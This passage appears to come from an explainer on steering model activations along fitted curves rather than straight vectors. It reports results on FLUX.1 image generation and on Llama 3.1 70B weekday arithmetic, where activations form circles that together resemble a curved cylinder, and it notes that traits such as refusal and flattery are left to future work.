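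They fitted a network that assigns each activation a position z on a curve γ, and steered by adding

γ(z + α) − γ(z)

If γ is a straight line, this is an ordinary steering vector. Otherwise the added vector depends on the starting point. In the fastest version of FLUX.1, a measure of how well the images changed in the intended direction rose from 0.108 with straight steering to 0.170 with curved steering. A measure of how far the images differ from a reference set fell from 47.9 to 28.6. Curved steering also did better on later stages of a concept when the researchers left those stages out of the fit, so it isn't limited to moving between known values. Butt and colleagues still had to supply the order of the levels.

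Even for weekdays, a single curve doesn't describe the activations well enough. When Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to add larger numbers of days, its predictions became less certain and its activations formed a separate circle for each range of numbers. Together the circles resembled a curved cylinder. A single curve through the average activations would mix confident and uncertain predictions. Steering around one of the circles changed the predicted day and kept the uncertainty typical of that circle.

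Refusal, flattery and persuasion have no agreed list of values, and they show in a whole reply rather than in the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues leave these traits to future work and say that a single manifold might not be the right object for them. A researcher would first have to find out which states exist and how they are ordered, both of which were known from the calendar in the weekday experiments.
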